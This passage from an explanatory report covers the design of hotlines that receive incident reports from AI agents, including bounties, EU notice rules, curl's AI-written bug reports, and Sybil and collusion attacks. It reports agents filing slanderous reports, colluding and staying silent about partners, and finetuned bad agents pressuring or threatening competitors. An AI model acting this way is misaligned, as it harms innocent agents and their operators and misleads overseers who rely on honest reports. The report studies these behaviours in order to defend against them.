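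Reporting real but trivial faults is an easier way to build up a record. An agent might find 126 posts with a missing label in an afternoon, and RepVote and EscRepVote would give it as much credit as for exposing 126 data thefts. Giving less weight to verdicts on minor reports makes this harder. If a missing label counts as 0.05 of a confirmed report, all 126 add up to 6.3, which is enough for only one lie under EscRepVote. It is better still for the receiver to keep a separate record for serious accusations, where trivial reports earn no credit.

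### Paying for true reports

Penalties alone give an agent with no stake in the outcome a reason to say nothing. If it reports, it may lose something, and if it stays silent, it never does. A bounty for confirmed reports can restore the balance. Suppose an agent gains B when a check confirms its report and loses L when a check refutes it. If it thinks the subject is guilty with probability p, reporting pays when

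p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (B + L)

With an equal bounty and penalty, agents should report only when they are more than 50% sure. On the invented platform, where 2% of agents are guilty, a careful witness to an apparent offence is only 29% sure, so it would stay silent even though its report is well worth checking. The bounty has to be about 2.5 times the penalty to make reporting worthwhile for that witness. At that ratio, accusing agents at random still loses money, because only 2% of random accusations would be right. Without a penalty, even a random accusation has a positive expected reward.

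*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a bounty pool for agents that detect others colluding. For example, an agent might notice that its competitors take turns winning auctions, report the pattern, and collect a bounty if a person or an automated overseer verifies it. The paper cites US financial regulation, where giving informants a share of the fines can bring in many more high-quality tips. It draws its designs from human institutions and does not test the bounty pool on AI agents.

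It also describes several ways the pool could go wrong. Agents might file false reports against competitors, and the work of checking them could overwhelm the system, especially if agents submit evidence that is hard to interpret. Agents might also take turns breaking the rules and reporting each other. They profit whenever the bounty is larger than what the offender loses, so a receiver should keep the bounty smaller than that loss.

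Idowu and colleagues add that reporting should not become an agent's most profitable activity, since agents might neglect their real work. They also warn that harsh penalties for collusion may discourage legitimate cooperation. A bounty could make this worse by giving every neighbouring agent a reason to make ordinary cooperation look suspicious.

Bounties suit offences that a check can clearly confirm or rule out with little effort. Where checks take a lot of work or are often wrong, a receiver can avoid silencing honest agents by penalising only a pattern of refuted reports, not an isolated one.

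### Warnings and suspensions in European law

European law takes this approach to people who report illegal content online. Under Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), as reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, a platform must first warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices and then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. The platform must assess each case individually, considering the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

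Considering the share of unfounded notices as well as their number avoids the problem with EscRepVote, because it distinguishes someone with five out of a hundred from someone with five out of six. The word "manifestly" also protects people who make reasonable mistakes. The punishment resembles RepVote's more than Backfire's, because the platform ignores the person's notices for a while but need not close their account. AI agents may need the warning even more than people do, since Yang and colleagues' merchants became more honest only after a reminder.

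Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from expert organisations known as trusted flaggers and to handle those notices without undue delay (*Article 22 Digital Services Act*). National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators award the status. According to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026), an applicant must show expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, independence from platforms, and careful, accurate and objective work. Trusted flaggers must also publish an annual report.

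Notices from a flagger with this status get a faster decision, but the platform does not have to agree with them. If a flagger sends a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform cannot withdraw the status itself, but it can take its evidence to the coordinator, which may suspend or revoke the status. A company that runs an incident hotline for its own agents could similarly have someone outside the accused team decide when to stop listening to a reporter. Otherwise, a team could silence an agent whose accurate reports embarrassed it.

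### Security reports to the curl project

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, has more experience with AI-written reports than most organisations. The reports it receives are about security flaws in code rather than misconduct, but a small team has to check them, and many have been wrong. From 2019, curl paid for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that connects software projects with security researchers.

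By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, and about 20% were what Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, called "AI slop" in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report took up three or four people, typically for half an hour or more each. At a 5% success rate, that is at least 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability.

The project already had two of the penalties described above. HackerOne lowered a user's reputation when curl rejected a report as not applicable, and curl banned people who submitted slop. Stenberg found that neither worked against newcomers, who could open another account the following week. He also considered a fee that curl would refund for proper reports, but in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) he decided against it because handling international payments would be a burden and a fee would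 keep out some people with real findings.

Instead, curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 the share was back to 15% or 16% and slop was no longer a problem.

Better AI tools are at least as likely an explanation for the change as the end of the bounty. Maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. Reports also rose to about twice the 2025 rate after the payments stopped, so money was not the only reason people sent them. Bounties had not always attracted slop, either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, and the number they received stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose.

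The better reports then overwhelmed the team. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, according to a Russian news article, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October every report involved AI and most were accurate, but the AI tools were still bad at judging whether a bug was a security risk and how serious it was. About ten new reports arrived each day for several days that month, according to his *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

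A batch from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for flaws, illustrates the new problem. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gave the team's verdicts on the 45 vulnerabilities it reported in November:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the recommendation in the wrong finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. Of the other 44 findings, 41 were real problems, but only five of those matched the scanner's description.

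A scheme with only two verdicts would have trouble scoring this reporter. If the 36 ordinary bugs count as refuted, the reporter's EscRepVote score is 0.003. If they count as confirmed, its score is 0.58 under EscRepVote and 0.90 under RepVote, and the reporter gains a lot of credit for trivial findings. A receiver of incident reports can avoid both results by adding a third verdict, "true but minor", that neither raises nor lowers the score.

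A third verdict keeps the score fair but doesn't reduce the work. To reduce it, curl has since 26 October 2026 asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, thought people were unlikely to publish a serious flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem. A receiver of incident reports could likewise put a report in the slow queue when the reporter calls the offence minor, and treat claims of great urgency with more caution. Public assessment is harder to copy, because it would expose innocent agents and their owners to unproven accusations.

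The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a time. A similar limit on unchecked incident reports would control the workload without penalising anyone for being wrong. It should have an exception for serious incidents, so that an agent with two reports of minor faults waiting to be checked can still report a data leak.

Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* that OSS-Scanner had sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team had a release due the following Wednesday and 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish alongside it, so it put off looking at the new findings until afterwards.

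## Dealing with new names, collusion and copies of one model

Every penalty for false reports depends on the reporter keeping the same name. At curl, a banned user could open another account the following week, and a program can open accounts much faster. The security company Wiz investigated Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that its 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and people could post as agents by sending a simple web request. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes.

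*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorted attacks into five types and found no existing system that defended against all of them. Each type can be adapted to target incident reports.

| Attack | Possible form in a reporting scheme |
|---|---|
| Self-promoting | An attacker has some of its agents break minor rules so that another can report them and raise its score |
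| Whitewashing | A reporter with many refuted reports returns under a new name |
| Slandering | One or more agents file false reports against a rival |
| Orchestrated | Some members of a group build up good scores while others lie, and then they swap roles |
| Denial of service | An attacker files so many reports that true ones go unread |

### One party with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced that term for one party acting under several identities at once. It proved that such attacks are almost impossible to prevent without a trusted authority that ties each identity to a separate party.

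A receiver could try to limit the number of new names by making each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. For example, the receiver might send a random number and ask for other numbers that, when scrambled together with it, give a result ending in a certain number of zeros. The newcomer can find them only by long trial and error, but the receiver can check them with one calculation.

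Requiring a solved puzzle for each name slows down only weak attackers. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can solve 500 puzzles at once, and harder puzzles would shut that agent out. The receiver also has to test all the names at the same time, or an attacker can use a single computer to solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of names.

Letting accepted agents vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three agents to vouch for it, an attacker who controls three accepted names can get any number of others accepted.

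Douceur concluded that large systems realistically need an authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later covered 90 papers, about half of which either recommended a trusted certifier or offered no solution. A company that runs all the agents on its platform can act as that authority because it issues their names, but a hotline open to any agent on the internet cannot.

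### Why cheap names hurt honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a community whose members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

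If names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. This doesn't work if members can freely change names, because a cheat can take the extra point from cheating and come back as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating with established members who cheat them. A newcomer then loses a point instead of gaining one, and this two-point difference outweighs the one point gained by cheating.

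These dues apply to honest newcomers too, and each such meeting produces one point in total instead of two. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this in a large community where names are free and a few members are malicious or make mistakes. They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that began verifying its members after someone deceived it. The atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

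The same problem undermines escalating penalties. Under EscRepVote, a new agent needs six confirmed reports to make up for one refuted report, but it can restore its starting score immediately by taking a new name. An agent that changes its name after every lie therefore never reaches the larger penalties. A good record gives it little reason to keep its name, because a newcomer's report already triggers a check. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this, and left populations that change over time to future work. To give agents a reason to keep their names, a receiver has to offer established reporters something that newcomers do not get.

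### Scores that extra names cannot raise

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no agent a special position. Standard PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is an example. An attacker can defeat any such function by creating a fake copy of the whole network. The copy of the most trusted agent has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so it gets the same score.

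The proof covers a fixed set of ratings. It assumes the attacker can create any number of names and have them rate each other, but cannot make honest agents trust them. A scoring function resists Sybils (the extra names) if none of the attacker's names can score higher than the attacker could with one name, or overtake an agent that had been ahead of the attacker.

Functions that calculate trust from a particular starting point, such as the receiver, can meet this standard. One of them, maximum flow, treats trust like water flowing through pipes from the receiver to each agent, where a higher rating makes a wider pipe. If all the trust in an attacker's names has to pass through a pipe that carries one unit, none of those names can score more than 1, however highly they rate each other.

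A fixed starting point is necessary, but it does not by itself stop agents from raising their scores by colluding. In EigenTrust, trust starts from the pre-trusted agents, yet in the earlier four-agent example M1 scores 8% with its accomplice and would score only 3% without it.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out another weakness of maximum flow in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*: it limits the score of each name but not the total. An attacker could put 500 names behind the same one-unit pipe, and each could score 1. If a score of 1 were enough to get a report checked, the receiver would have to make 500 checks. To prevent this, the receiver could set a single limit on the total number of checks for all the names whose trust comes through that pipe.

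### What 500 names can do

Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a single report from a newcomer triggers a check, so an attacker with 500 names can use up 500 checks. A receiver that makes 20 checks a day would need 25 days to get through them. During that time, a true report about the attacker might be waiting in the same queue.

An attacker can reuse names whose reports have been refuted. Under EscRepVote, a name with one refuted report has a score of 1/3, so two such names can reach the 2/3 threshold by accusing the same agent. The attacker can therefore use its 500 names to force another 250 checks. After a second refuted report, it takes four names to trigger a check, and after a third it takes seven. In total, the attacker can force more than 1,100 checks before its names' scores are too low to trigger another.

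Wrong verdicts add to the damage. If checks confirm 20% of false reports by mistake, 500 false reports will lead the receiver to punish about 100 innocent agents. An attacker could instead use ten names, one after another, to accuse a single rival. If the checks err independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will wrongly confirm an accusation.

The table compares four defences against an attacker that has 1,000 units of money and up to 500 names, all with the same operator (the person or organisation that runs the agents). It counts only the first check each name can help trigger.

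| Defence | Checks the attacker can force | Cost to an honest newcomer with a true report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | It may wait behind the attacker's reports |
| An entry fee of 10 units per name | 100 | It has to pay, and cannot report if it has no money |
| An operator must vouch for each agent | None if the operator refuses, 500 if it is in on the attack | It cannot report if its operator refuses |
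| A starting score of 1/3 instead of 2/3 | 250 | It gets no check unless another agent accuses the same subject |
| A cap of five checks per operator per week | 5 a week | It may have to wait if its operator's other agents have used up the cap |

The low starting score does more harm than good. It halves the number of checks an attacker can force, but it also means that a lone honest witness's report, which would otherwise always be checked, never is. The attacker can always add a second name to an accusation, while the witness may be the only agent that saw what happened.

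Entry fees have a similar drawback. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fees exclude people who have little to gain from taking part, and an agent that reports misconduct often gains nothing. Refunding the fee for confirmed reports only partly solves this. On the invented platform, a careful witness's report is 29% likely to be true, so the witness would still lose an average of 7.1 units of its 10-unit fee.

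Vouching works better if agents can choose among sponsors, since an operator is unlikely to vouch for an agent that is trying to report the operator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that reputable organisations could issue signed digital credentials for particular abilities. A similar organisation could vouch for reporters.

The cap is the only one of the four whose protection doesn't weaken as one operator adds names. The receiver also needs an overall limit, because even one check for each of Moltbook's owners would mean 17,000 checks. Larger operators may need a higher cap, but the receiver should base it on something like verified activity, because an attacker could raise a cap based on the number of agents by registering more.

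The receiver should reserve some checks for reports from agents without an operator it recognises. Choosing these reports at random would not work during an attack, because with two checks a day and 500 fake reports in the pool, a true report would have about a 0.4% chance of being checked each day. The receiver can first discard reports from agents with no proven contact with the agent they are reporting. Hoffman and colleagues describe systems that require such proof, for example a record signed by the other party. If the platform keeps the record, honest reporters have no extra work, but bystanders also need a way to prove what they could see.

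### Instance, model version or operator

A receiver can attach a reporter score to a running agent instance, the model version behind it, or the agent's operator.

| | Running instance | Model version | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps no memory | It cannot learn from a penalty, and may stop running before it files a second report | The score still describes the model, but penalties do not deter it | The operator can remember the penalty and correct the agent |
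| The operator updates the model | The score describes a model that the agent no longer runs | The new version has no record | The record continues but may be out of date |
| The operator copies the agent | Copies either start again or inherit a score that only one of them earned | All copies share a score | All copies share a score and a cap on checks |

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it. Johnson notes that many agents remember nothing between interactions, so an agent may not know it was sanctioned in the previous round. The system therefore has to enforce sanctions by restricting access, because the agent may not change its behaviour.

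Scores for model versions build up quickly because many operators use the same models, but they can't separate honest users from dishonest ones. In Ye and Steinhardt's prompted runs, the good and bad agents used the same model with different instructions, so they would have shared one score. An attacker could also lower the score for everyone else using the model. If checks had confirmed 750 of a model's 1,000 reports, adding 500 false reports would cut the confirmed share from 75% to 50%.

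Operators have lasting records and something to lose, which makes them the best target for penalties and caps. But an operator may run both a careful agent and a careless one. It may also protect its score by stopping its agents from reporting at all.

A receiver can use the model version's record as the starting score for each operator, then update it with the verdicts on that operator's own reports. Suppose checks have confirmed 60% of the reports from a model version, and the starting score counts as four verdicts. An operator that then has two reports confirmed and eight refuted gets a score of (2 + 4 × 0.6) / (10 + 4), or 0.31. The receiver should still log which instance filed each report, so that it can trace a bad batch to one faulty agent.

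A hotline can score operators without knowing who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed certificates that give each person a single pseudonym in each community, with no link to their real identity, and showed that standard encryption techniques could make this work. If an issuer gave each operator one pseudonym for a hotline, the hotline could score operators and limit their checks, and operators could not escape a bad record by changing names. An agent reporting its own operator would still need a separate route, since the operator would control the certificate.

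### Reporters that make the same mistakes

Honest agents that run the same model are not independent witnesses, even if they have separate operators. A standard formula estimates how many independent reporters a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the number of reporters and c is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Ten reporters with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more reporters hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c, which is 1.67 in this case.

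The formula is exact for averages of equally accurate estimates, but only a rough guide for accusations. If two reporters each accuse an agent with probability p, the receiver can directly calculate the chance that both accuse it, which is p² + c × p × (1 − p).

On the invented platform, careful reporters accuse 60% of guilty agents and 3% of innocent ones. A second, independent accusation raises the chance of guilt from 29% to 89%. If the two reporters' accusations have a correlation of 0.6, both reporters accuse 50% of guilty agents and 1.8% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio for the two accusations together is then about 27 instead of 400, and the second accusation raises the chance of guilt only to 36%.

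Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

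These percentages are not correlations, so a receiver cannot use them as c in the formula. They also leave out how often two models go wrong on the same question. For accusations, that frequency is what matters, because two reporters that wrongly accuse the same agent automatically agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. Among cases in which at least one of the two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer.

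*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It averaged 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people would be worth about 3.6 independent forecasters. Forecasts may exaggerate the problem for incident reports, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. An incident has already happened, so reviewers may be able to establish what took place from a good log.

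None of these studies measured false accusations, so a receiver has to test its own reporters. It could show two of them 1,000 staged cases in which an innocent agent looks suspicious. If each reporter wrongly accuses 3% of the agents, both would accuse the same agent in about one case if their errors were independent, and in about 18 cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Until it has such figures, the receiver should count several reports from copies of one model as little more than one report, and give more weight to reporters that relied on different evidence.

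A model that checks a report could also confirm a false one because it misread the log in the same way as the reporter. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Using a checker from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it.

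### Joint accusations and mutual silence

Agents can also coordinate deliberately. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few of their finetuned bad agents send messages to get others to file reports, or to threaten competitors. Hoffman and colleagues note that one slanderer usually does little harm, so attackers have reason to work together. They also describe a trade-off. If a score reacts strongly to accusations, a group can quickly destroy an innocent agent's reputation, but if it reacts weakly, a guilty agent can misbehave for longer.

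A group that behaves well except when it slanders one victim looks much like a group of honest witnesses to a real offence. The receiver can learn more by comparing reports that checks have refuted. Suppose two agents have each falsely accused 20 of the same 1,000 subjects. If each had chosen its victims at random, they would share fewer than one on average, so sharing ten would be a strong sign of a connection.

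A connection between two agents could come from collusion or from a shared model. In either case, the receiver should stop treating them as independent, but it should penalise them for collusion only if it has other evidence, such as messages in which they planned the reports.

Searching for colluding pairs will miss better-organised groups. Hoffman and colleagues describe attackers that never deal with each other directly but accuse anyone who has accused another member of their group. Such groups are harder to find than groups whose members all deal with each other, and finding even those is computationally hard in a large network.

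Agents can also collude by not reporting each other. Suppose an agent reports 60 of the 100 guilty strangers it sees and none of its 20 guilty partners. Its reporter score depends only on the reports it files, so the 20 unreported partners don't affect it. An agent that never reports anyone keeps its starting score, whether it is protecting others or has seen nothing wrong.

Agents can keep quiet about each other's incidents without having agreed to. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to leave negative feedback when a seller or buyer deserved it. Users apparently held back because they feared getting negative feedback in return. Agents that can report each other have the same reason to hold back.

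A receiver can look for unreported violations by randomly checking agents that nobody has reported, but on the invented platform it would take about 120 checks to find one guilty agent. Staging incidents takes less effort. The receiver can have an agent witness the same violation by its usual partners in some trials and by strangers in others. If the agent reports 18 of 20 strangers but only 3 of 20 partners, it is almost certainly protecting its partners. If it rarely reports either, the cause may be the model it runs, since Ozer and colleagues found large differences between models.

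### AgentReputation

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a reputation system for markets where AI agents do software work. Each time someone verifies an agent's work, the system records the task, the result, the verification method and its strength. It keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task and uses the cards to decide which jobs an agent can take and which data it can access. Agents also put up collateral, which they can lose for poor work.

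In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate but only ten security audits, all verified by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 30 audits with an 85% success rate, verified by experts. The system ranks the newer agent higher for an important audit, because success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing and expert review is stronger evidence than a scan. A receiver of incident reports could similarly give more weight to verdicts from careful checks.

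Chishti and colleagues present a design but no experiments. The design concerns how well agents work, not whether their accusations are true. It stores proofs of the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can alter. This stops anyone from secretly deleting a bad record, but the agent can still return under a new name. The paper leaves open how to treat newcomers, but suggests higher collateral, low-risk trial tasks or demonstrations of ability. It also warns that agents could collude with the verifiers who approve their work, and recommends assigning verifiers at random and having others cross-check important results.
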